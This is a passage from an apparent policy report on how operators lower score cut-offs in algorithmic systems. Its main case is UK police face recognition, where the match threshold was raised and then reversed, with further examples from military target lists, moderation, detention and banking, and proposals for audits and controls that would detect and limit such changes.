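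It also matters whether reviewers judge a case before or after they see the software's recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. Their participants answered first and still deferred to the software, so the force should also record the first answer and put the case on hold if the two disagree. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgements produced better results than either alone. However, reviewers who see only flagged people already know the software's answer, so a blind check has to include some people the software did not flag.

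Independent review also takes time. A force should measure how long a proper review takes, including the search for other evidence, to work out how many names its reviewers can handle.

Reviewers must be able to refuse a name without being punished for it. Some Israeli officers said that they in effect had to treat Lavender's output as an order, and training against automation bias would not help an analyst in that position. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that senior people are at fault if they tell staff, through standing procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

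Analysts can be penalized informally for refusing targets. If a unit counts approved targets per day, every refusal lowers an analyst's total, so the unit should count a refusal as a completed review. A superior who overrules a refusal should have to record a reason and the evidence for it. An inspector can ask for a month's refusals and check how many were overruled, on what evidence, and whether the analysts who refused most often are still reviewing targets.

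## The same problem in policing, content moderation, immigration detention and banking

British police have left a public record of moving a cut-off, which armed forces hardly ever do. In autumn 2024 they raised the cut-off for face searches of a national database because the software was wrongly flagging too many women and Black and Asian people. Within weeks they restored the old cut-off because officers were getting fewer leads. Unlike the military cases, this one has an independent test of the software at several settings, and figures for how many searches returned a possible match before and after the change.

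### Why the police cut-off went up and came down again

The Police National Database holds about 19 million images of people photographed in custody. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, a trained operator can search for the face in the database. The software scores the stored images for similarity and returns those above a cut-off, which police call the face-match threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results reports around 25,000 searches a month.

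The Home Office commissioned the tests in winter 2023, alongside work to increase face searching significantly. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later urged forces to run more than the roughly 250,000 searches they made in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, draws on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. It reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered a higher cut-off, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". The NPCC reversed the change the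 following month. Biometric Update, summarising the inspectorate's later report, dates both the order and the reversal to November 2024, but on either account the higher cut-off lasted only weeks.

At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% means that about 3,500 searches returned somebody instead of 14,000. The forces complained about losing the other 10,500. To judge that complaint, the NPCC needed to know how many of those searches had returned the right person, but the figures that became public count only searches that returned anyone.

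In the laboratory test, even the strictest setting lost only about 7% of the correct matches that a much looser setting found. If real police images behaved like the test images, at most 15 of the 56 possible matches per 100 searches could have been correct, and the rest were false. But CCTV stills are usually of worse quality than the test photographs, so correct matches may score lower and a strict cut-off may lose many more of them. The forces could have been right that they were losing good leads, and they could have found out by checking a few hundred of the lost matches.

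### Errors at each setting

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan, by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers in several ways and mixed reference pictures of them with about 180,000 police custody images. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this collection and 3,914 for people who were not. Any match the software returns in the second set of searches is false.

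The false match rate here is the share of those second searches that return somebody, whereas the false positive rate used for target lists is a share of people. Each search compares a face with 180,000 images, so a false match rate of 2.7% per search is a tiny rate per image.

The next table applies the measured rates to 2,000 searches, assuming that half are for people in the collection and half for people outside it.

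| Cut-off | Right person found | False matches | Share of right results among those added by the latest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | – |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 96% |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 2% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more of the right people and adds only two false matches. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds five more and adds 104 false matches. The invented target list showed the same pattern, but these figures come from real software. Someone who looked only at the share of right people found would see it rise towards 100% and might think every reduction was an improvement.

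False match rates also vary very widely around the average, depending on the ethnicity and gender of the person in the searched photograph.

| Group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
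| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Age mattered too. At 0.80 the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

A false match harms someone in the database who looks like the person in the photograph and is usually from the same group. A Black woman with an old custody photograph is therefore much more likely than a white man to come up as a possible suspect when police search for a stranger of her own ethnicity and gender.

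Newspapers reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, based on rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at a cut-off of 0.80. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five to one, but a Black woman's photograph returns a false match seven times as often as it does at 0.80. Because the ratio can fall while false matches become more common for both groups, a reviewer needs to see the rates themselves. The hundredfold figure is also imprecise. The test included only 60 Black women, so the true rate for Black women at 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and the white women's rate is based on only a handful of errors.

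A strict setting also misses people in some groups more often than in others. At 0.90 the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people in the collection, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. The NPCC's higher cut-off may therefore have lost proportionally more correct matches for Black people, both suspects and missing or dead people whom police were trying to identify.

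Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would say which cut-off police use, but the Home Office says that at that cut-off the software returned the true match in over 99% of the test searches. The laboratory measured 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the cut-off police use is probably about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, roughly one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the test collection returned somebody else.

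Real rates could be higher, because the police database has about 100 times as many images as the test collection and every extra face is another chance of a false match. When the laboratory tested software for live cameras, the false match rate rose from one in 57,000 to one in 5,700 as the list of wanted faces grew from 1,800 to 18,000, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The police database also has a different mix of people from the balanced test collection, so multiplying the laboratory's rates by 100 would not reliably give the real rates.

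The mix of people searched for also affects who is wrongly matched. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if the searched photographs had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At a cut-off of 0.70, white men then made up 29% of the wrong people at the top of the results, the largest share of any group, because police look for so many of them. Black women made up 9%, although they accounted for about 1% of the arrests in the calculation.

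### The official defence

The Home Office replies that the software does not decide anything. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer looks again, and police must treat the result as intelligence and find other evidence before they act. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database for the NPCC, told DESIblitz that the decision to go back to the old threshold "was not taken lightly" and was meant to best protect the public.

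This defence is better than its equivalent for a target list because the operator can see both faces. Edakoth and colleagues found that even untrained volunteers caught some of the false matches that a commercial algorithm let through. The harms also differ. If following up a wrong lead does one-ninth as much harm as missing an offender, the cost rule puts the cut-off for a lead at 10%. A police force might reasonably look at a list of mostly wrong faces, so long as it does nothing to those people until it has other evidence.

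*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a November 2026 announcement by the inspectorate HMICFRS, says that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a face recognition match. Roughly a third of officers wrongly thought that a match counts as evidence of identification or were unsure whether it does. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately.

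Most of the audits meant to catch such cases were missing. National rules require each force to examine 1% of its face search records. According to NPCC figures, two of the 43 forces in England and Wales audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had appointed no auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none.

It is unknown whether the looser setting led to any wrongful arrests. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported none from searches of the database up to November 2025. A year later the inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any. With so few audits, the lack of reports is weak evidence that there were no errors. False matches do lead to arrests. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton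 after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he says he has never visited. Without his match score, it is impossible to tell whether a higher cut-off would have prevented his arrest.

The claim that the stricter setting damaged police work has a similar gap in evidence. Inspectors found that forces could not clearly show that face searches had improved their performance, and often lacked the information to judge. London's Metropolitan Police is a partial exception. Mike Neville, a former detective, obtained figures showing that the force identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025. Software identified 2,126 of them, about a fifth, and people identified the rest. So a force with a strict cut-off would lose some identifications, but it would still have other ways to identify suspects.

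The return to the old setting fits the definition of drift. The only new evidence about errors came from the laboratory, and it supported raising the cut-off. The forces opposed the higher cut-off by citing a count of results. They may have had a sound case about the harm done by offenders they could no longer find, but to make it they needed to show how many correct matches were lost. Inspectors later found that forces were not collecting that kind of information.

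The way the threshold was set made this outcome more likely. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister Sarah Jones (2026) explains that one chief constable sets it for all forces on the NPCC's behalf, and that the Home Office gives no guidance on it. The people who wanted more leads were therefore colleagues of the person who chose the cut-off, and nobody represented the people in the database when it was chosen.

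### How the change became known

The bias took years to reach the public, and the reversal more than a year.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests of the updated software find more false matches for women than for men |
| March 2024 | The laboratory shares its first findings with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias |
| October 2024 | Ministers learn of it |
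| Autumn 2024 | The NPCC raises the cut-off and lowers it again |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |
| The following week | Journalists reveal that police had raised the cut-off and reversed it |

The dates for the Home Office and its ministers come from an earlier answer by Jones. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls it disappointing that officials had not told the regulator earlier, "despite regular engagement" with the Home Office and police bodies.

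The laboratory's published report gives error rates at five settings but does not mention which one police had used or that they had tried a higher one. The Home Office's summary refers to "the operational setting" without giving a number. An outsider reading both would have learned that the software could be biased, but only the internal documents showed that police had fixed much of the problem and then undone the fix.

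### The current position

The replacement is late. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, made by Idemia, and would test it in police work early in 2026. In March 2026 the minister expected those trials "in the coming months" and put the cost of the new national system at £26 million. By November the plan was to let police use it in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The inspectorate has recommended a deadline of December 2027 for the national system.

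Police have meanwhile kept using version 5.5 of the software, whose algorithm dates from 2020, although the latest version is 5.9. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the maker as saying that later versions had greatly reduced the bias. If that is right, the NPCC had to choose in 2024 between a biased setting and a less productive one partly because the software had not been upgraded.

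The Home Office says the new algorithm "can be used at settings" without significant differences between groups. That assurance covers only those settings, so it no longer applies if police forces get too few leads and someone lowers the cut-off below the tested range.

One recent figure suggests that the demand for results has not eased. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites the inspectorate for a count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. CaraComp sells face comparison software, and its figure may cover local police databases as well as the national one, so it can't be compared directly with the 56% and the 14%. If the figures are comparable, searches now return a possible match more often than they did before the cut-off went up.

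The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, announces plans for a statutory framework and an independent oversight body that will be able to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government says the body will also be able to pause deployments.

### Live cameras and published settings

Police treat the cut-off differently when they use live face recognition, in which cameras scan people in the street and compare each face with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* lists the settings that forces have made public. The Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, and its minimum before that was 0.6. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its policy allows a lower figure only "with a full rationale" in the deployment application. Essex Police has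 used 55, on a different scale, since August 2024 and explains its choice on its website.

The Metropolitan Police's results are very good compared with others in this field. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science research service, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%.

False alerts from live cameras expose the police to complaints in a way that false matches from database searches do not. An officer who acts on one stops an innocent person in public, who may be carrying identification and can complain the same day. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the cameras misidentified in 2024, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He took the Metropolitan Police to court. The High Court ruled for the force in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera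 pilot*, but the force had to defend its practice in public. A false match from a database search may be only a name that an operator dismisses, or a name in a file, and the person never hears of it. This probably explains part of the difference in strictness, though live systems also search much shorter lists, which makes high precision easier.

A written rationale is a modest safeguard because an inspector can later ask for the document and check whether the force gave a reason. It doesn't stop a force from lowering the cut-off, and the Labour MP Dawn Butler has pointed out that police don't need a judge's permission to do so. For the national database, outsiders can't even find out what the cut-off is.

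A published cut-off can still be wrong. Essex Police said it would set its system at "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed that the figure came from tests of another company's software. Different algorithms score on different scales, so those tests could not show whether 0.6 was right for Essex's system. The force later paused its deployments over possible accuracy and bias problems.

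Two tests of the Essex system at its actual setting of 55 then gave very different results. The National Physical Laboratory found that it recognised 89% of people on the watchlist, and the laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reported no statistically significant differences between groups at that setting. University of Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past police cameras and found that it recognised 50.7%. False alerts were extremely rare in their trial. A force that learns its cameras miss half the people it is looking for has a reason to lower the cut-off. Because Essex publishes its cut-off, people outside the force could at least see it change.

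### Moderation, detention and banking

Moderators, immigration officers and bank investigators also act on scores, and their superiors may want more results or fewer. Whether the cut-off slides under that pressure depends a good deal on which errors reach the people who set it. Three invented examples illustrate the differences.

Suppose a social media company hides a comment when its software is at least 90% sure that the comment breaks the rules. During a war, managers want users to see less abuse, so they lower the cut-off to 60% for one region. If the software is well calibrated and 100,000 comments a day score between 60% and 90%, with an average of 75%, the change hides 75,000 abusive comments and 25,000 legitimate ones each day. Some of the people who wrote them will notice and appeal, and the company can restore their comments, but only after the discussion has moved to other subjects.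 The errors are easy to find because the people affected know what they wrote. But users in other regions see no change, so the complaints come from one place and are easier to dismiss.

Suppose an immigration agency uses a risk tool that recommends either detention or release. To detain more people, the agency removes "release" as an option. The risk scores and any log of them stay the same, but the effective cut-off for detention drops to zero. Say the tool used to recommend release for 400 people in every 1,000, of whom 380 would have turned up for their hearings. If officers follow the new recommendations, the agency detains all 400, including those 380, to prevent 20 from disappearing.

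The agency will find it hard to see this mistake. When a released person disappears, the agency records a failure, which may make the news, but when it detains someone who would have turned up anyway, it records only that the person was at the hearing. The agency can therefore only find reasons in its statistics to detain more people, unless it releases some people with similar scores and counts how many come back.

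In a bank, the pressure can push the cut-off up instead of down, as it does in any force whose reviewers are the bottleneck. Suppose the software flags suspicious payments and the investigators can handle 500 alerts a month. A manager raises the cut-off until 500 remain. Most of those alerts are worth pursuing, which looks like good performance, and no innocent customer has reason to complain. The errors are the payments just below the cut-off that nobody opens. Checking a sample of them would probably mean paying for more investigators, so it will happen only if somebody wants it done.

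A target-ranking system is most like the detention example, because the errors that are a reason to lower the cut-off are easy to see, but someone has to look for the errors that are a reason to raise it.

### What carries over to war

The police case is good evidence that demand for results can lower a cut-off even when the people in charge know what the effect will be. The chiefs were not in combat and had a laboratory's findings in front of them, but they still gave way within weeks. An army at war has stronger reasons to want results and less time to argue. The police case therefore makes B.'s account of the lower threshold for Lavender more plausible, but it can't confirm that account, because one organisation yielding to pressure shows only that another could.

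The case also supports asking for error rates by group. The overall false match rate was 2.7%, but the rates for individual groups ranged from about zero to 9.9%. A target-ranking system may also make more errors about people of a particular occupation, district or dialect, and its average error rate would not show this.

Much of the rest of the comparison with policing does not apply to military targeting. Police can release a man they have wrongly arrested, apologise and compensate him. He may still lose his job or suffer worse, but he has some remedy, which is not true of the victim of a mistaken strike. An official who cites police practice to defend a loose cut-off for military targets ignores this difference, the most important one. A police match is supposed to start an investigation, so the comparison is fair only if the target list does too.

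Police also have a better chance than soldiers do of learning that they were wrong. A suspect can produce an alibi, a lawyer can ask for the footage, and a court may throw out the case. A civilian killed by mistake cannot contest the decision, and the witnesses may be on the other side of a front line.

Face recognition is also easier to test. The laboratory knew who its 401 volunteers were, so it could tell whether each match was right, whereas a military tester may have only disputed labels to check against.

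British police answer to a data protection regulator (the ICO), an inspectorate and the courts, and a national laboratory tested their facial recognition software at the government's request. The ICO's audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. No comparable body has published a test of Lavender or Maven at different settings. The regulators did not uncover the British reversal, since officials had not even told the ICO about the bias. But when journalists obtained the documents, the laboratory's error rates were already public, so anyone could estimate what the change had meant. If a document about a military cut-off leaked, readers would have no such error rates to compare it with.

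## Detecting a lowered cut-off and preventing the next one

An inspector with access to a force's computers can use its records to find out whether the cut-off fell, without first settling who was a real target. The inspector therefore starts with the records and reviews a sample of cases afterwards to measure the damage. People outside the force have only the results to work from, and in war even those are usually disputed.

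### Start with the log and the scores

The inspector should ask for every cut-off value the force has used, with the date, the area, the software version and the name of whoever set it. The inspector also needs each approved case's score at the time of approval, because a later version of the software may have overwritten it. A log of settings alone would miss names added by hand, such as the about 1,200 that an Israeli officer added to the home-tracking software.

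Rescoring the same old cases with each software version, as described earlier, also shows how far an update loosened the standard. In the invented population, a cut-off of 3.0 marks about 135 of every 100,000 non-members, and 2.9 marks about 187. If a new version marks 187 of 100,000 known civilians with the cut-off still at 3.0, the update wrongly marks as many civilians as lowering the old version's cut-off to 2.9 would have. The new version may also find more members, so the inspector should run both versions on known members too.

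The next step is to plot the scores of approved cases by day, alongside the number of targets that headquarters asked for. It helps to plot both the lowest score each day and the score that 5% of the day's approvals fell below. The lowest score may come from a typing error or a case with unusually good evidence from elsewhere, but a single odd case can't shift the 5% figure much. The inspector should take figures for demand from orders, briefings and messages as well as formal quotas, and ask staff about demands that nobody wrote down.

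| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores drop suddenly after demand rises | Somebody lowered the cut-off | Who did it, and what reason they recorded beforehand |
| Scores fall slowly while approvals stay level | The force is working its way down the list | Whether anyone noticed or approved this |
| Scores stay level while approvals rise | New evidence, a new software version, a wider definition or a looser review | Old cases rescored, definitions, sources per case, share of names rejected |
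| Scores drop during an enemy attack and recover afterwards | Possibly a justified change | Intelligence that predates the drop |

Even if scores fall when demand rises, demand may not be the cause. An enemy offensive would increase demand and might also justify a lower cut-off. Intelligence about the offensive may have been the reason for the change if it reached the commander beforehand, but probably wasn't if it first appears in a memo written a week after the change.

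### Compare definitions and training labels

The inspector then compares the successive definitions of a target, with their dates, and does the same with the training labels, looking at how people who appear in two training sets were labelled in each. If 500 ministry employees were labelled non-members in March and members in May, somebody widened the definition in between, even if the written orders don't record it. The inspector should also check the training data for people the force has killed. If they were entered as members, somebody must be able to give the evidence for that label.

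Labels can also be wrong when nobody has changed them. Wolf describes software trained in a place where most of the targets belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. The software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign that someone is a target. If the force then uses it in a region where the civilians belong to the same ethnic group as the targets, it may mark many more civilians as targets. The inspector should check where the training cases came from and whether the force has moved since.

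### Two samples that answer different questions

For the first sample, the inspector draws approved cases at random and gives them to reviewers who see the evidence but not the score, the date or the original decision. The inspector should shuffle together cases from before and after the suspected change, because reviewers whose standards have loosened may otherwise judge the later cases more leniently. Reviewers should also get the same amount of later evidence for both periods, since there has been more time to gather confirmation for older cases.

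This sample shows how accurate the list is and whether the files support the decisions. It is poor at detecting a small slip, such as when the force lowers its cut-off from 3.0 to 2.9.

| | People marked | Members | Non-members | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 3.0 | 10,606 | 9,256 | 1,350 | 87% |
| Cut-off at 2.9 | 12,203 | 10,337 | 1,866 | 85% |
| Added by the change | 1,597 | 1,081 | 516 | 68% |

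Precision falls by 2.6 percentage points before rounding. If the inspector checks 300 names from each list, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, which is larger than the difference. The looser list would look more accurate than the stricter one nearly one time in five. The inspector would have to check well over 2,000 names from each list to have a good chance of detecting the fall.

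The second sample comes only from the 1,597 people between the old cut-off and the new one. With 300 of them, the estimate would be about 68%, with a range from 62% to 73%. Even 100 would give a range of 58% to 77%, well below the 87% that the force may still be quoting. An inspector who can take only one sample should usually take this one, because it covers only the people the change added.

The sample doesn't prove that anyone lowered the cut-off, because people who score between 2.9 and 3.0 are members 68% of the time whether or not the force marks them. The log shows that the force started marking them, and the sample measures the harm. If the log is missing, the scores on the list can show the change instead. With the cut-off at 2.9, about 39 of 300 names drawn at random from the list would score below 3.0, and none would if the cut-off were still 3.0.

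The inspector should also trace each sampled case to its final outcome. If reviewers reject 30% of the wrong names, about 360 of the 516 added non-members remain on the list, though some may never be attacked. Whether the change was defensible depends on the test for a justified change set out earlier.

### Working from hit rates outside the force

A journalist or legislator may know only how often a force acted and how often it was right. In policing, the hit rate is the share of searches that find something illegal. Suppose a force's searches rise from 10,606 one year to 12,203 the next, and its successful searches rise from 9,256 to 10,337. Dividing the 1,081 extra successes by the 1,597 extra searches gives 68%, the same figure as in the inspector's second sample.

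The calculation works only if nothing else has changed. If fewer people carry drugs in the second year, the hit rate falls even though officers are as strict as before. The hit rate can also stay level when officers lower their cut-off, as in the earlier example of the "red" and "blue" drivers.

Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel developed the threshold test to get round this problem. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, they assume that an officer who stops a driver forms an estimate p of the chance that the driver is carrying something illegal, and searches if p is at least t. Then

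search rate = share of stopped drivers with p ≥ t

hit rate = average of p among drivers with p ≥ t

The values of p for each ethnic group in each police department follow a curve whose average and spread are unknown. The cut-off t is a third unknown. Only two figures are known, the search rate and the hit rate, so many different cut-offs would fit the data for a single group in a single department.

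The test solves this by using many departments at once. It assumes that each curve combines a group effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every group. With four groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns and 800 known rates, which is enough to estimate the cut-offs.

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

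| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated cut-off | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |

The hit rates for white and Black drivers differ by only three points, but the estimated cut-off for white drivers is about twice as high. In Raleigh, the two measures lead to opposite conclusions. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which would suggest that police were stricter about searching Black drivers, but the threshold test estimates a lower cut-off for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%). Police in Raleigh may have found it easier to tell which Black drivers were carrying contraband, partly because more of them had it in plain view.

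To check the method, the researchers also replaced ethnic group with day of the week and with season. They expected little difference, and the test found little. An investigator could use a similar substitution to look for drift in a target list, with months in place of ethnic groups and military units in place of departments. This would take at least about three months and five units. Computing time should not be an obstacle, since *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) presents a version that can run more than 100 times faster. Researchers have used the method on tens of millions of stops, including in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017).

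The test can indicate discrimination where there is none if police search more readily in some neighbourhoods and those neighbourhoods have more Black residents. It can also be misleading if officers suspect some groups of more serious crimes, which might justify a lower cut-off. For a target list, the assumption about separate effects would be the weak point. If bombing empties one district in one month, the population changes for one unit and not the others, which may show up in the test as a change in the cut-off.

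### When nobody agrees on who was a target

The biggest obstacle to detecting a lowered cut-off in war is that a strike, unlike a car search, doesn't settle whether the suspicion was right. The attacker may call the dead man a fighter while his family calls him a civilian, and both may have reasons to say so. Armed groups sometimes hide their losses or claim people who never fought for them.

Suppose an investigator looks into 100 strikes on individuals in each of two months.

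| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fighters | 60 | 50 |
| Confirmed civilians | 15 | 20 |
| Disputed | 25 | 30 |
| Possible hit rate | 60–85% | 50–80% |

The share of targets confirmed as fighters fell and the share confirmed as civilians rose, which is what a lower cut-off would produce. But depending on how the disputed cases are resolved, the true hit rate could have fallen from 85% to 50% or risen from 60% to 80%. Checking more strikes would not narrow that range unless it also settled disputed cases. The investigator can settle a random sample of these using evidence that neither side controls, such as employment records or membership documents from before the war.

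Official records would help, but they are often poor. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has shut down most of its civilian-protection work. An outside investigation can establish that many people were wrongly struck, and may find a pattern consistent with a lower cut-off, but proving that the cut-off fell usually requires a document, a log or a witness.

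### Controls on the next change

A force should name one person in each area who may lower the cut-off. This stops engineers and shift officers from lowering it informally, and gives an investigator someone to question. This safeguard is weak on its own. British police had a named chief constable in charge of their face-match threshold, but the threshold was still lowered under pressure from colleagues.

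That is a reason to give the job of measuring errors to people who are not judged by output. The commander can still decide how much harm a missed fighter would do, but a separate team should calculate how many civilians the new cut-off would mark as targets, and should be able to block any change it has not measured. This team may become too cautious, because nobody will blame it for the fighters who escape. It should therefore report both the civilians marked and the fighters missed, and answer for estimates that turn out badly wrong in either direction. It also needs secure funding. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing.

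A commander who must give written reasons has to state what has changed, but staff can copy the same paragraph from one form to the next. This could also happen under South Wales Police's rule that a lower setting needs a full rationale. Numbers are harder to reuse, so a request to lower the cut-off from 3.0 to 2.9 should state that it is expected to add 1,081 members and 516 non-members. The force should later compare this forecast with the results.

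An expiry date returns the cut-off to its old, stricter value unless someone renews the change. This suits a temporary threat, but the date may fall in the middle of an operation, and routine renewals can make a temporary change permanent. A renewal should require the same fresh evidence as a new change. The commander should have to apply a few days before the permission runs out, so that nobody has to decide in a hurry.

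The force should check a sample from the added band before it strikes anyone in that band. If each case takes two hours, ten analysts working ten-hour days can check 100 cases in two days. The case for this control is very strong because no check of the old list can replace it. But those analysts aren't reviewing current targets in the meantime, and a difficult case could take far longer than two hours.

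The simplest automatic stop is software that refuses to pass on anybody below the authorised cut-off. This needs no statistics and would catch a slip to 2.9 immediately, but it wouldn't catch a wider definition or a looser review. To detect those changes, the force could check 50 random names a week against independent evidence and halt the list if 12 or more are wrong. At a cut-off of 3.0, this check would cause a false alarm about once a year. It would halt the list in five weeks out of six if precision fell to its level at a cut-off of 2.5, but in only about one week in 14 if precision fell to its level at 2.9.

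A stop at the wrong moment could leave troops or civilians exposed, and an enemy might learn to trigger it with decoys. The force can limit that danger by stopping only the ranked list, so that soldiers can still defend themselves and commanders can still strike targets found by other means. A named commander could lift the stop for a fixed number of hours and record the reason.

Headquarters should not set quotas for how many names targeting staff produce. The best argument for a quota is that planners need to know how many aircraft and bombs to prepare, but they can work this out by asking how many cases meet the existing standard. A ban on quotas stops the size of the list from setting the cut-off and gives analysts a rule to cite when a superior demands more names, though it won't stop a minister from asking why there are so few targets.

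### Too slow, too secret, too easy to evade

These controls are too slow for some emergencies. If an attack is hours away, people may die during two days of checking. But a force can check the bands at 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7 in quieter weeks, give the commander the results in advance, and repeat the checks when the population changes. It can also keep striking people above 3.0 while it checks those below. In the earlier example, the list of people above 3.0 lasts 42 days, so two days of checking would interrupt the campaign only if the force waited until the list had almost run out.

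Even if delay counts as a military disadvantage, as it does on Wolf's reading of "feasible", that would be a weak reason to refuse a short delay that spares hundreds of civilians from being marked as targets.

The force has good reason to keep some details secret. If an enemy learns that changing phones often raises a score, it can tell its members to keep their phones. Knowing only that the cut-off is 3.0 on an unpublished scale would help it very little. Error rates by district are more sensitive than the cut-off, because they could reveal where the force has few informants. Inspectors with security clearance can see all of this, and the public could still learn how many times the cut-off changed and whether anyone checked the added cases first. British police have published the settings of their live cameras without obviously losing effectiveness.

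Evasion is the most serious of the three objections. Staff can split a large reduction into steps too small to need approval, widen the definition, drop a source or keep a separate list outside the software. The controls can cover some of this:

- Measure every change from the last setting that the force checked, so that ten steps of 0.1 count as a full point.
- Treat a new definition, a new software version or a dropped source as a change to the cut-off.
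- Match every strike to a logged case, and investigate strikes that have none.
- Keep a copy of the log outside the unit, with each entry containing a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain.

Only the blind review can detect an analyst who has started to accept weaker evidence. No procedure will stop a force's leaders from lowering the standard if they want to and they control the inspectors. A procedure can still require them to sign for the decision, which may matter later to a court or a parliamentary inquiry.

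### What current rules require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires Britain and most other NATO members to verify targets. But it does not mention logs, expiry dates or quotas, so a force can argue that it does not have to adopt any particular one of these controls. Article 36 requires a legal review of new weapons and methods of warfare, but it is debatable whether software that only recommends targets counts as a method of warfare.

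NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine requires the validation and legal assessment described earlier. According to Wolf, neither it nor the equivalent American procedure separates deciding that someone belongs to a class of targets from later finding the right person. The approvals that the Israeli military describes likewise cover individual targets, not changes to the score at which people come to an analyst's attention.

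The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. According to the Brennan Center, it requires senior leaders to review weapons that can identify and fire on targets without human involvement, and to ask whether they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". A system that ranks people as targets for a human to approve is not such a weapon. A 2024 presidential memorandum on AI in national security requires testing and other safeguards more generally, but agencies have broad discretion to waive these safeguards, including when following them would seriously impede critical operations.

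The directive may soon change. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited new threats and lessons from Iran, and expected the rules to change more often.

### What the pending bills would add

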